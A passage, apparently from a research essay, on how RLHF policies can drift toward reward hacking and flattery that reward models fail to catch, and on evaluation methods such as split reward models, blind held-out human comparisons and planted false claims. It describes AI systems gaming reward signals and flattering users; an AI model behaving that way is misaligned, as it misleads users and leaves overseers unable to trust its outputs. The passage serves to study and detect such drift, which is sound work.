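Dynalize is less exposed to this loop because a separate model writes its penalties, but training still favours habits that neither the reward model nor GLM 5.2 penalises. Fresh human labels don't rule out drift either, since raters may enjoy being flattered. These are inferences from how the methods work, and none of the experiments above directly tested for joint drift.

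The usual training measurements can't reveal that the reward model has become inaccurate on the policy's new outputs. The reward still rises, the members of an ensemble still agree, and accuracy on old comparisons may even improve. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a partly independent check by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in two, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because both models had the same pretraining data, the gap between their scores may understate the inaccuracy.

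Better evidence would come from people whose judgements are never used in training. They could compare responses from the current policy with those from an earlier checkpoint, without knowing which is which. About 400 comparisons are enough to put a win rate of 45% two standard errors below an even split, far fewer than the tens of thousands of labels used to fit a reward model. To detect flattery, the judges should know the right answer and should not be the users being flattered. Developers can also plant false claims in prompts and count how often the policy agrees with them. The counselling experiment lacked a blind comparison by psychologists who had no part in training the reward model.
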